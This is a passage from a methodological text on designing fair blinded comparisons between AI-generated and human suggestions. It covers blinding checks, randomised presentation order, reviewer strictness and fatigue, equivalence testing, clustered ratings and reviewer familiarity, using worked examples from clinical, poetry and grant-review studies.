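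The two indices can also agree. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues applied them to a trial in which cardiologists guessed whether AI or a sonographer had initially interpreted a heart scan. James' index was 0.68, and Bang's was 0.07 for the AI and 0.09 for the sonographers. All three values suggest that the cardiologists were mostly guessing or unsure.

How often people answer "don't know" depends on how researchers put the question. In *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) give an example from a heart trial where 29% of patients at one hospital and 72% at another answered "don't know". They recommend dropping the option and making everyone guess. Their index is the difference between two groups in the share who guess a given answer. For machine suggestions, that is the share of machine items that reviewers call "AI" minus the share of human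 items they call "AI".

The urology study shows why the comparison matters. The table gives Bang's index, calculated from the percentages and "unsure" counts that Hack and colleagues report, with 120 answers for each source.

| Abstract written by | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73 | 44 | 3 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 69 | 5 | −0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67 | 51 | 2 | 0.13 |
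| Gemini 3 Flash | 59 | 57 | 4 | 0.02 |

The urologists could hardly distinguish Claude's abstracts from human ones, although the 0.24 suggests that they could recognise human writing. Leaving out the unsure answers, they called 62% of the human abstracts human and 60% of Claude's. They did better with GPT-5.5, calling 57% of its abstracts "AI" compared with 38% of the human ones. Blinding in this study therefore held better for Claude's abstracts than for GPT-5.5's.

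### Treatment plans for body dysmorphic disorder

People with body dysmorphic disorder are intensely preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice or cannot see. In one treatment, they face feared situations without habits such as checking mirrors or covering up. The therapist orders these exercises by difficulty in a plan called an exposure hierarchy. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5 could write these plans.

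The study used 72 invented patients who differed in age, gender, the body part that worried them, how detailed the description was, and insight (how far they recognised that their beliefs about their appearance were inaccurate). GPT-5 wrote a ten-step plan for each patient. Two specialists wrote plans for 18 of the same patients, and a third specialist reviewed and refined those plans.

Three other specialists then scored all 90 plans from 1 to 5. They did not know the source of each plan or that a machine had written any of them. The researchers had told them that the plans came from trainees in a pilot training programme. This cover story removed suspicion of AI more thoroughly than just hiding each plan's source would have.

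| Quality | GPT-5, mean | Specialists, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.81 | 4.80 |
| Specificity | 4.70 | 4.69 |
| Variability (range of difficulty) | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Safety | 4.90 | 4.89 |
| Overall quality | 4.66 | 4.61 |

Only the difference in variability was statistically significant. At least 95% of the scores on every scale were 4 or 5, which left little room for a difference to appear and complicates the study's agreement figures. Safety scores were lower for patients with no insight, whoever wrote the plan.

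The reviewers' optional comments were more critical. Of the 14 comments that a plan was too difficult for the patient, 13 were about GPT-5's plans. But GPT-5 had written 80% of the plans, so about 11 would be expected from its share alone. Jonathan and colleagues still consider misjudged difficulty the model's main weakness, and point out that none of the five scales measured it directly.

After the scoring, the researchers told the reviewers that AI had written some of the plans. They then showed each reviewer 18 pairs, each with one plan by GPT-5 and one by a specialist for the same patient, and asked which plan was by GPT-5 and how confident the reviewer was, from 0% to 100%. The three reviewers were right in 10, 6 and 1 of the 18 pairs. Together they were right in 17 of 54, or 31%, while guessing at random would average 50%. Their confidence averaged 56% and was no higher when they were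 right.

The machine's plan always appeared at the top of the screen, so a reviewer's habit of choosing one position looks exactly like a judgment about the source. A reviewer who could not tell the plans apart but picked the lower one as the machine's 70% of the time would score about 30%, close to the actual result. A reviewer who favoured the upper one would have seemed good at detecting AI. If the researchers had randomised the positions, either habit would have averaged out to about 50%.

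The reviewer who was right once in 18 pairs chose the lower plan 17 times. That may have been a habit, or the reviewer may have found the two kinds of plan easy to tell apart but mistaken which kind came from the machine. The other two reviewers were right in 16 of 36 pairs (44%), which is compatible with chance. The result therefore does not support a firm claim that the plans were indistinguishable.

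The guesses also cannot show what the reviewers believed while scoring. They scored the plans one at a time, thinking they were reading trainees' work. When they guessed, they knew that one plan in each pair was the machine's and could compare the two directly. The advantage of asking only at the end is that the question could not affect the scores.

### When reviewers recognise quality

Jonathan and colleagues suggest that their reviewers expected AI to write worse plans and used quality as a clue to the source. In the group's earlier study, which compared plans by GPT-4 and specialists for obsessive-compulsive disorder, reviewers rated the specialists' plans clearly higher and recognised GPT-4's between 67% and 94% of the time. This fits the idea that recognition becomes easier when one source is better, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models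 and disorders.

A correct guess may mean that the reviewer recognised the machine's style or noticed that its advice was worse. Only the first is a failure of blinding. Reviewers may also identify a machine because its answers are unusually good. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined survey participants suspected of answering with a language model. Readers found answers more polished and detailed when they came from participants whom automated checks had flagged, and the researchers think this partly explains the readers' own suspicions.

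Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients who feel better may guess that they received the real drug. Petroff and colleagues recommend asking patients for their guess soon after treatment, before its effects can influence the answer. Studies of suggestions have no equivalent moment, because reviewers see a suggestion's style and substance at the same time.

Researchers can ask reviewers to explain their guesses, as Moore and colleagues did. A reason such as "not how a clinician writes" suggests a style clue, while "too general" may describe a real defect. Researchers can also compare scores by guessed source. If suggestions guessed to be AI-generated score lower, the suspicion may have lowered the scores, or the suggestions' poor quality may have caused the suspicion. A blinding check cannot separate these explanations, but researchers can do so by randomly assigning source labels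 to identical texts.

### How little a small check proves

A result of 50% correct is weak evidence that blinding worked when there are few guesses, though it is often taken as proof. With 10 right out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. Reviewers who could recognise the source 60% of the time would get 10 or fewer right in about a quarter of such checks. With 50 right out of 100, the interval narrows to about 40% to 60%. Bang's index is just as uncertain in small samples, and the 0.40 from 30 items has an interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.69. These calculations treat every guess as independent, so the true uncertainty is usually greater when a few reviewers supply all the guesses.

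An average can also hide large differences between reviewers. When Russell and colleagues used a prompt to make machine articles sound more human, one of the five frequent users missed all 30, while each of the others caught at least 26. A study should therefore report each reviewer's guesses as well as the total.

### Rewriting everything in one style

Researchers can try to remove style clues by having a language model rewrite every item in the same style, a method called style normalisation. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) did this with research proposals. Reviewers in a small check then guessed the source with 50% accuracy.

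Text rewritten by a language model tends to sound machine-written. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite human essays while keeping their content, and Pangram 4, a commercial detector of AI prose, flagged 94% of the rewritten essays as AI. If human and machine suggestions were both rewritten this way, both would have a similar machine-sounding style. That would be fair, although reviewers who dislike the style might mark everything down.

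The ideas in a text can still reveal its source after the text is rewritten. Rajendhran and colleagues built a detector, IdeaLens, that reduces a document to an outline and judges its content rather than its wording. It flagged only 3% of the rewritten human essays as AI. The researchers also gave people outlines of AI-written stories and had them write the stories in their own words. IdeaLens flagged 68% of those 50 stories as AI, while Pangram flagged 8%. A human reviewer may not notice what software can detect.

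Researchers should not remove every clue to a suggestion's source. According to Rajendhran and colleagues, AI ideas more often contain generic details, make claims that go beyond the evidence and leave out drawbacks. In a treatment suggestion, a missing side effect is a clue to the source and also a serious fault. If a rewriting model added the side effect, it would improve the blinding but make the evaluation less accurate, because reviewers would no longer see the fault.

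Even a careful rewriting prompt can alter content. Si and colleagues told the model not to change the meaning, but also to delete numbered citations and update any mention of Claude or LLaMA to the latest version. The first author checked every human proposal by hand for lost content. For medical suggestions, someone outside the panel should compare each rewritten item with the original, because a changed dose or a dropped "unless" could reverse the advice.

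Some studies evaluate style as well as content. Clarity and empathy were two of the six qualities rated in the glucose-monitoring study, and patients would read the answers as written. Rewriting the clinicians' answers in the system's style would have changed their scores for reasons unrelated to the clinicians. Rewriting is better suited to supporting a claim about the content of suggestions than one about the text people will receive.

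Giving both sides the same template and word limit changes the items less than rewriting them does, but researchers need to check that the writers kept to both. Hack and colleagues asked the models for 230 to 250 words, and 35 of the 45 abstracts ran over. If researchers rewrite the items, they should put both sources through the same process so that the rewriting doesn't become a clue. They can also give some reviewers the originals to see whether the rewriting changed the scores as well as the guesses.

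## Random order, fair comparison and what counts as one observation

In *randomised presentation*, chance decides where a suggestion appears on the screen, when it comes up and who reviews it. Blinding hides the suggestion's source, and a study can do either without the other. When reviewers in the body dysmorphic disorder study guessed which plan in each pair was GPT-5's, they saw no labels, but the machine's plan always appeared at the top. The experiments where participants read a text with a stated author were randomised but not blinded, because chance decided which author they were told.

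### Which side the machine is on

Suppose reviewers compare pairs of equally good suggestions but pick the one on the left 60% of the time. If the machine's suggestion is always on the left, it wins 60% of the comparisons. If a coin toss decides the side, the machine's suggestion wins 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50%, which is the correct rate for equally good suggestions.

Randomising the sides removes the bias caused by reviewers who habitually choose one side, but their habit still makes real differences look smaller. Suppose reviewers judge half of the pairs on merit, with the machine winning 70% of those, and choose by side in the other half. The machine then wins 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 60% of all pairs, which halves its lead from 40 percentage points to 20.

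Coin tosses can also come out unevenly. With 20 pairs, there is about a one in nine chance that the machine's suggestion appears on the same side at least 14 times. If it appears on the left 14 times, reviewers who have no preference between the suggestions but pick the left one 60% of the time would choose the machine's 54% of the time. Researchers can prevent this by *counterbalancing*, which means putting the machine's suggestion on each side exactly ten times and choosing at random which pairs have it on the left.

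The order effects measured in recent studies are mostly small. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people read or listen to pairs of AI answers, one after the other, and rate each from 1 to 100. The second answer scored about 2.6 points higher, whether people read or listened. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), reviewers also favoured the second answer, by about 5 percentage points, but the order was not counterbalanced, so stronger models may have supplied more of the second answers.

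A fixed position can make a result impossible to interpret. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered multiple-choice questions from several sets. In one set of hard science questions, the correct answer was always the first option. People chose the first option 38.2% of the time in that set, compared with 20.9% in sets with a random order. The researchers treat the gap as a position bias, but anyone who knew the answer would also have picked the first option.

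To measure whether reviewers tend to favor one side, researchers can show them the same pair twice with the sides swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared model answers in several languages, did this with 10% of its pairs, and reviewers gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. Some of that consistency may come from memory. *FiRE* (2026), on machine translation, did not use this test with human reviewers because they might remember the sentences or their own earlier verdicts. It is safer to show each pair in one order to half of the reviewers and in the reverse order to the rest.

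### Neighbouring items, tired reviewers and strict ones

The items that a reviewer has just seen can also affect a score. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn) found that a poor item could push the next score up or down. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues) likewise found that judgments changed with the order of the items. A push away from the previous item is called a contrast effect. For example, one reviewer for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next ones as less subjective than they otherwise might have.

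The remedy is to give each reviewer a separate random order. If everyone sees the same order, neighbouring suggestions shift everyone's scores in the same direction, and averaging scores from more reviewers does not help. Separate orders turn this bias into noise. They may also lower agreement between reviewers, and the Estonian researchers think this partly explains why their reviewers differed.

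Contrast effects do not appear everywhere, and slower changes in raters' standards may matter more. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters were no harsher just after seeing a strong model. But for the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and individual voters became harsher over time. When voters chose a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start.

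A drift of that size would add about ten points in six months. A study that rated human suggestions in spring and machine suggestions in autumn could therefore find the machine's suggestions worse only because the reviewers' standards had changed. Mixing both sources in every session prevents this, and side-by-side comparisons are less affected by drift.

Fatigue depends on how long the work lasts. Broukhim and colleagues found that ratings stayed stable over 20 pairs, even though people worked faster towards the end. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three reviewers labelled texts over many batches, and the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. Agreement fell most steeply in the batches where two of the reviewers produced more long runs. This looks like inattention, but a batch in which one label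 was more common would also produce longer runs.

Tired reviewers may also stop distinguishing good items from bad ones. In *The honesty behind tears*, participants rated five photographs in a row. They judged tearful faces to be more honest, but this effect had shrunk by the last photograph. Random order spreads tired judgments evenly over both sources, so fatigue favors neither, but researchers need shorter sessions to keep reviewers from missing differences they would otherwise notice.

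Reviewers also differ in how strict they are. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative proposals by teams, four reviewers scored the same submissions, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. If the strictest reviewer had scored only machine proposals and the most lenient only human ones, the human proposals would have led by about 2.3 points because of strictness alone. *Balanced assignment* avoids this by giving every reviewer the same number of items from each source, so that each reviewer's strictness affects both averages equally.

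*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a programme in which reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent's interviews. The reviewer's identity predicted a score far better than the fortnight in which the interview took place. Reviewers come and go in a long project, so a change of reviewers could look like a change in the agent. The recommended remedy is to have two reviewers score part of every batch and at least one reviewer work on all the batches. Correcting each person's scores by a single number may not be enough, because the same reviewer can be strict on one scale and lenient on another.

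### What randomising cannot repair

Presentation order is randomised only after the items have been written and chosen, so randomising it does not make the comparison fair if the machine had the easier cases.

The two sides may have worked under unequal conditions. The Kenyan doctors described earlier had little time for each case, and shuffling their answers could not make up for that. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, researchers should report how much time people had and what resources they could use. For full credit, they must also explain how they motivated people and how long a typical question took. Few reports meet even the first requirement. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images. Forty-nine included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

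Choosing items after reading them can also bias a comparison. Suppose the quality of a system's suggestions is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Someone who generates ten and correctly picks the best will get one that is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations, or about 0.9 points, above the system's mean. That is larger than the gap between the machine and the clinicians in the glucose-monitoring study. Comparing the selected suggestion with a person's only attempt would therefore measure the selector's skill as well as the system's.

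Kobis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, tested the effect of selection with poems by GPT-2, an early language model. In one group, the researchers chose which machine poems to enter against poems by professional poets, and in the other they drew the machine poems at random. Readers could not reliably recognise the selected poems as machine-written, but they could recognise the random ones. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), readers also preferred the human poems more strongly when the machine poems were drawn at random.

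Selecting which outputs to test is legitimate when the selection matches the study's claim. If doctors will always choose from ten drafts, a study should test chosen drafts. It should also give the human writers the same chance to choose, and report how many drafts each side produced. Whoever selects should follow a rule written in advance. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), the researchers had a model write 30 poems and kept 20, to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics. They then lost two of the 20 to recording problems. Their reasons for selecting were reasonable, but someone who drops one of two similar poems may well keep the better one.

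Topics and lengths also need to be matched before the reviewers start. In the glucose-monitoring study, the clinicians could not choose their cases and the system answered the same questions, so topics were matched, but lengths were not. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), another account of that study, reports that reviewers correctly named the source in 81% of their ratings.

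### Diagnoses and orders for older patients

Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ran a randomised, blinded review with a margin for what would count as equally good. They trained a neural network on records of primary care visits by people aged 65 and over at Penn Medicine, a US health system. It learned to predict which diagnoses and orders (tests, scans and referrals) clinicians would enter for a patient. They then fine-tuned a second version on visits to 25 clinicians whom colleagues had recommended as good diagnosticians.

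Ten primary care clinicians, paid $1,000 each, acted as reviewers. Each received 80 randomly assigned visits and studied the patient's chart and a list of diagnoses and orders. The lists came in equal shares from the general model, the peer-recommended model and the clinician who had seen the patient. Reviewers did not know the source of each list. They marked every entry they disagreed with and added anything they thought was missing. The main outcome was the number of disagreements per visit, counting both unwanted and missing entries. The researchers dropped one visit because of a data error, which left 799.

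| | General model | Peer-recommended model | Actual clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits reviewed | 266 | 267 | 266 |
| Diagnoses on the list, median | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Diagnosis disagreements, median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra diagnosis disagreements, mean (90% interval) | 0.31 (0.09 to 0.53) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.53) | – |
| Orders on the list, median | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Order disagreements, median | 1 | 2 | 0 |
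| Extra order disagreements, mean (90% interval) | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.6) | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.7) | – |

"Extra" means more than for the actual clinicians' lists. (Streiffer and colleagues print these differences with a minus sign, because they subtract the models' disagreements from the clinicians'.)

The researchers had set an *equivalence margin* of one disagreement per visit, so they would treat any average difference smaller than one as unimportant. To claim equivalence, they needed the whole confidence interval to lie between −1 and 1. The convention is to use a 90% interval, which amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. Both models met this criterion for diagnoses but not for orders.

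The models' order lists were longer, which gave reviewers more entries to reject, but length does not explain the whole failure. When the researchers used the proportion of disagreements instead of the count, diagnoses again passed and orders again failed. The medians suggest that reviewers mostly objected to orders they considered unnecessary, while for diagnoses they typically objected that one was missing, whoever had made the list. Some of the rejected orders may have been harmless alternatives, since clinicians can choose between several equivalent laboratory tests.

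These results measure agreement with clinicians' judgment. The models were trained to imitate clinicians, so they could omit a diagnosis that clinicians often miss in older patients without any reviewer objecting. Streiffer and colleagues acknowledge this and want larger panels to repeat the review. They did not register or publish a protocol beforehand, so readers cannot independently check that they set the margin before they had the data.

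### Why "no significant difference" is not "equally good"

Both models drew significantly more diagnosis disagreements than the clinicians did, as their intervals exclude zero, but both were also equivalent to the clinicians under the chosen margin. A significance test checks whether the difference could be zero, and an equivalence test checks whether it is small enough to ignore. Both results can hold in a large study because it can detect small differences.

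A small study can fail to show either a difference or equivalence. If the researchers had reviewed a tenth as many visits and found the same average difference of 0.31 for the general model, the interval would have been about three times as wide, running from −0.39 to 1.01. They would have found no significant difference, but they could not have claimed equivalence either, because the interval would have included one extra disagreement per visit for the model. A paper that reported only the lack of a significant difference could easily leave readers thinking that the model was as good as the clinicians.

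The poetry study makes this kind of claim in a heading that calls machine poetry "indistinguishable" from human poetry. Readers labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the machine poems as human, with 150 judgments of each kind. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from −9 to 13 percentage points, so readers may have had no ability to tell the poems apart or a modest one. To support the claim, the researchers would have needed to say in advance how large a gap still counts as indistinguishable.

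The result then depends on the margin. A margin of one disagreement per visit is wide when the typical list has four diagnoses and the typical clinician's list draws one disagreement. With a margin of half a disagreement, both models would have failed on diagnoses too, since both intervals reach 0.53. Researchers should therefore justify the margin by its consequences for patients, and readers who find it too wide can apply their own to the published interval. A non-inferiority test is for showing only that the machine is no worse than a person, so just the unfavourable end of the interval has to stay within the margin.

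### Sixty ratings of twenty items

The width of an interval depends on the number of observations, which can be counted in more than one way. If three reviewers each rate the same 20 suggestions, the study has 60 ratings. These are not 60 independent observations, because the three ratings of each suggestion all depend on its strengths and faults. An unusually good suggestion, for example, would get high ratings from all three reviewers.

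The correction uses the within-item correlation, which measures how closely ratings of the same item resemble each other, from 0 for no more than ratings of different items to 1 for identical. With m ratings per item and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations for estimating the average is

effective number = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With a correlation of 0.52, the 60 ratings count as 60 / (1 + 2 × 0.52) = 60 / 2.04, or about 29 independent ratings. The standard error is therefore √2.04, or about 1.43, times the value calculated for 60 independent ratings, so an interval calculated as ±0.20 should be about ±0.29. The 60 ratings would count in full if the correlation were 0, and as only 20 if it were 1, because the second and third reviewers would then add no information.

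Adding reviewers soon stops making the average much more precise. Five reviewers would produce 100 ratings of the same 20 items, but these would be equivalent to only about 32 independent ratings, and even an unlimited number of reviewers could not raise that above 20 / 0.52, or about 38. Sixty items rated once each would give 60 independent ratings. However, a study with one rating per item cannot measure agreement, so most studies have to balance more items against more reviewers.

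When a study compares two sources, the relevant correlation is the one between reviewers' scores within each source. In the glucose-monitoring study, single reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.27, but much of that came from a shared preference for the system's answers. The correlation was 0.15 among the system's answers alone and 0.05 among the clinicians' answers. Three people scored each answer, but Guo and colleagues list no term for the individual answer in their main analysis. With correlations this low, adding that term would probably widen the interval by at most about a tenth.

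Other groupings can matter more than the item. Chen and colleagues found that votes cast in the same week tended to be correlated, perhaps because of news or changes to the website. The standard error of the monthly drift was 0.07 percentage points when they accounted only for votes on the same pair of models, and 0.18 when they also accounted for shared weeks. Because the 1.26 million votes came from only 68 weeks, they provided far less information about the drift than the same number of independent votes would have.

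### When reviewers are a sample too

Sometimes the reviewers are everyone whose opinion matters. If a hospital committee decides which alert changes to adopt and all its members rate the suggestions, the result applies to that committee, and only the suggestions are a sample. But most papers are meant to support conclusions about clinicians or experts in general. The reviewers are then also a sample, and another panel might have given a different answer.

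Balanced assignment cancels differences in how strict reviewers are, but not differences in how much they prefer one source. In *Too Late to Prune*, all four reviewers favoured the same group of submissions, with effect sizes from 0.24 to 0.72. More submissions would give a more precise estimate of each reviewer's preference, but would not show what a fifth reviewer would think.

If reviewers' preferences for the machine vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error of the average preference among three reviewers is at least 0.5 / √3 = 0.29, however many items they rate. Because three people are also too few to estimate the variation well, the 95% interval is about ±1.2 points, which could exceed most of the differences in this field. With ten reviewers, the interval shrinks to about ±0.36 points.

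*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) showed that results look more certain when the analysis ignores the fact that each reviewer rates several items. The study used 350 conversations that the same 123 people had all labelled for safety, and simulated a comparison between two models, one of which had 30% of its responses altered at random. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew reviewers afresh for each conversation and 0.045 when it kept the same people. In another dataset, each group of reviewers had labelled its own batch of 20 comments. Allowing for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result on accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

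The simplest way to treat reviewers as a sample is to calculate each reviewer's average difference between the two sources and analyse those differences, with one observation per reviewer. Researchers can also fit a model that treats both reviewers and items as samples, as Broukhim and colleagues did. But the model should let reviewers differ in their preference between sources as well as in their strictness. Si and colleagues ran three tests on their ratings of research ideas, counting each review, then each idea, then each reviewer as one observation.

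The people who write the human suggestions are a sample too. Six clinicians wrote the human answers in the glucose-monitoring study, so it has only six human observations for a claim about how clinicians in general write to patients, however many answers each one wrote. With so few writers or reviewers, researchers should also report each person's result.

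## How reviewers' prior familiarity changes their judgments

Two reviewers can disagree about the same suggestion because one of them already knew something about it, even when its source is hidden and its position is randomised. A reviewer's *familiarity* is what they knew before the study, and it can concern four things.

| Familiarity with | For example, the reviewer | It can help them notice | It can lead them to |
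|---|---|---|---|
| The topic | has treated diabetes for years | errors, omissions and old ideas | favour their own school of thought |
| The particular material | once treated the patient in the case | details missing from the written summary | fault a suggestion for ignoring facts the system never had |
| The accepted answer | knows what the specialists decided | a departure from a sound decision | reject a reasonable alternative |
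| The system | has used it or built it | its habitual mistakes | recognise its suggestions despite the blinding |

Familiarity varies between items as well as between people. A cardiologist who judges 30 cases may know the topic in ten and the patient in one.

Researchers sometimes recruit people because of what they already know. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark that sets AI agents open research problems. It lets the agents search the internet because the researchers who wrote the original papers had confirmed that they knew of no published work answering the follow-up questions. An outsider could hardly have given that assurance, and even specialists may need to search for earlier work before they notice that an idea is old.

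### Four awkward cases

A reviewer who wrote one of the human suggestions already knows the material and will probably recognise their own words, which would unblind them for that item. The glucose-monitoring study prevented this by never giving clinicians their own answers to score. But a clinician who had answered a question and then scored a colleague's answer to it would still have had their own answer in mind.

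Reviewers who know how a case ended are prone to hindsight bias, because they have information that nobody had when the decision was due. Knowing whether a patient had a rare tumour, for example, affects whether a suggestion to scan for one looks wise or wasteful. Knowing the outcome affects judgment in a similar way to knowing the accepted answer, since both give the reviewer a result to compare the suggestion with. The two can differ, though, because patients sometimes recover after poor decisions.

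A developer who built the system is familiar with it but may know nothing about medicine. They also have an interest in its success, which is worth distinguishing from familiarity because an engineer at a rival company might know the system equally well and want it to fail.

An outsider to the subject may still be familiar with machine writing. Members of the public who use chatbots every day, like the freelancers who often wrote with language models, may recognise it better than a specialist does.

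### Closeness to the topic in grant review

Some of the best evidence on topic familiarity comes from studies of research funding, where experts judge proposals without an answer key. People wrote these proposals, so the studies show how expertise affects judgment in general, but not how experts judge machine-generated work.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school, which received 150 proposals on endocrine-related disease. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists, some who had published on the disease and some who had no connection with it. Each scored a random set of 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

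To measure closeness, a librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers compared these with the keywords on each reviewer's publications. After adjustment for differences between proposals and between reviewers, the most distant reviewers scored proposals 0.86 points higher than the closest ones (standard error 0.33, 95% interval about 0.2 to 1.5). Proposals were assigned at random, so closer reviewers cannot have been harsher simply because they received worse proposals.

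If outsiders were only less certain than experts, their scores would be more scattered but have the same average. The experts' average was lower, so Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more in a proposal, and that most of the extra things they notice are faults. They considered whether reviewers were marking down rivals, but judged that the overall pattern did not fit that explanation. They had no measure of how good the proposals really were, so the experiment cannot show whether the experts' lower scores were more accurate or just more severe.

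The most novel fifth of proposals also scored lower, and a reviewer's closeness to the topic did not change this. A little novelty, however, raised scores. Novelty here meant the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The novelty result is less certain than the closeness result, because nobody can assign novelty at random and very unusual proposals may really be worse on average. If it holds for machine suggestions, replacing experts with outsiders would not make judgments of unusual ones fairer.

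Another large study, Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), found that grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were kinder to projects close to their own area. It concluded that they were both better informed and more biased about these projects. An earlier version, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), explains how to separate the two effects. Better information should help strong applications and hurt weak ones, because a close reviewer can more easily tell them apart, while bias should shift both in the same direction.

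Li used almost 100,000 funding applications and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Often-cited scientists may be better, so Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. In the 2013 version of the paper, each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality.

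Unlike Boudreau and colleagues, Li had a measure of quality, based on citations to publications that matched the application. Scientists often publish the proposed work even when the NIH turns them down, so the measure covered rejected applications too. Committees with close reviewers were better at identifying the applications that later received more citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of the published study, reports Li's estimate that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality because they partly reflect what is fashionable in a field, and close reviewers are likely to share those preferences.

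The two studies differ in ways that could explain why closeness raised scores in one and lowered them in the other. NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications in committee, while the medical school's reviewers worked alone on anonymous proposals. Li measured reviewers' links to the applicant's work, whereas Boudreau and colleagues measured overlap in subject matter. Experts may be hard on ideas they understand well and generous to people whose work they value, but neither study tested this directly.

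If assignment is balanced, specialists' general harshness lowers both human and machine scores. Familiarity changes the gap between human and machine scores only when it affects them differently, which can happen if machine suggestions contain more of the faults that only specialists see, or if specialists recognise and favour the human suggestions.

### Expert and lay reviewers of emotional support

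Lay reviewers can miss a feature of a machine's answer even when researchers ask about it directly. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-5.6's replies to people who had posted on Reddit to vent or ask for advice. The model answered each post three times: with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist.

The study examined whether supportive replies soothed the person, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the person's own account of who was to blame and why. Endorsement is sometimes right, but it can also harden a mistaken view. In automated scoring of 8,930 replies, the friend's replies contained more endorsement than the therapist's.

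Two people from a university's professional counselling programme coded 60 of the replies. On the survey platform Prolific, 94 US adults each read one post with its three replies in random order and filled in a simplified version of the same form. They were not told until the end that a language model had written the replies.

The two trained reviewers both marked a form of endorsement as present in 30 instances. A majority of the lay reviewers marked it in 18 of these, or 60% (95% interval 42% to 75%). When both trained reviewers marked endorsement as absent, the lay reviewers agreed 86% of the time. They were better at noticing soothing, which they caught in 86% of the instances.

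| Reply written as | Helpfulness, lay mean (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| No special role | 2.73 |
| Friend | 2.87 |
| Therapist | 2.78 |

Lay reviewers rated the three kinds of reply almost equally helpful. These ratings alone would show no important difference between the friend and the therapist, although the two treated the person's account quite differently. Chi and colleagues do not report helpfulness ratings from the trained reviewers, so it is unclear whether those reviewers would have preferred one kind of reply or only described it better.

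The expert standard is also less reliable for endorsement than for the rest. The two trained reviewers had a weighted kappa of 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement. The 30 instances are those on which they agreed, so these were probably the clearer ones. Lay reviewers might do worse on subtler cases, or the experts might have no settled view of them either.

Lay reviewers are the right people to judge whether a reply feels helpful, since the users will mostly be lay people too, but their ratings are weak evidence about faults that take training to notice.

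### Scientists judging hypotheses from their own papers

In the largest study of this kind, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge machine-generated hypotheses about questions from the scientists' own papers. The reviewers therefore already knew the topic, the material and an answer. The researchers reasoned that authors are the best-informed and most motivated judges of ideas that extend their work.

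The researchers collected 121,640 preprints (papers that authors post online, usually before peer review) from biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted the background, the central puzzle and the authors' hypotheses from each one. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses after seeing only the background and the puzzle. If any sentence in the background or puzzle was too similar to the authors' hypotheses, the researchers discarded the text so that the models could not just rephrase the authors' answer.

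The researchers gave each author five of the resulting hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. Authors rated how novel, feasible to test and likely to be true each one was, on scales from 1 to 9. They also said how willing they would be to pursue each one in future work.

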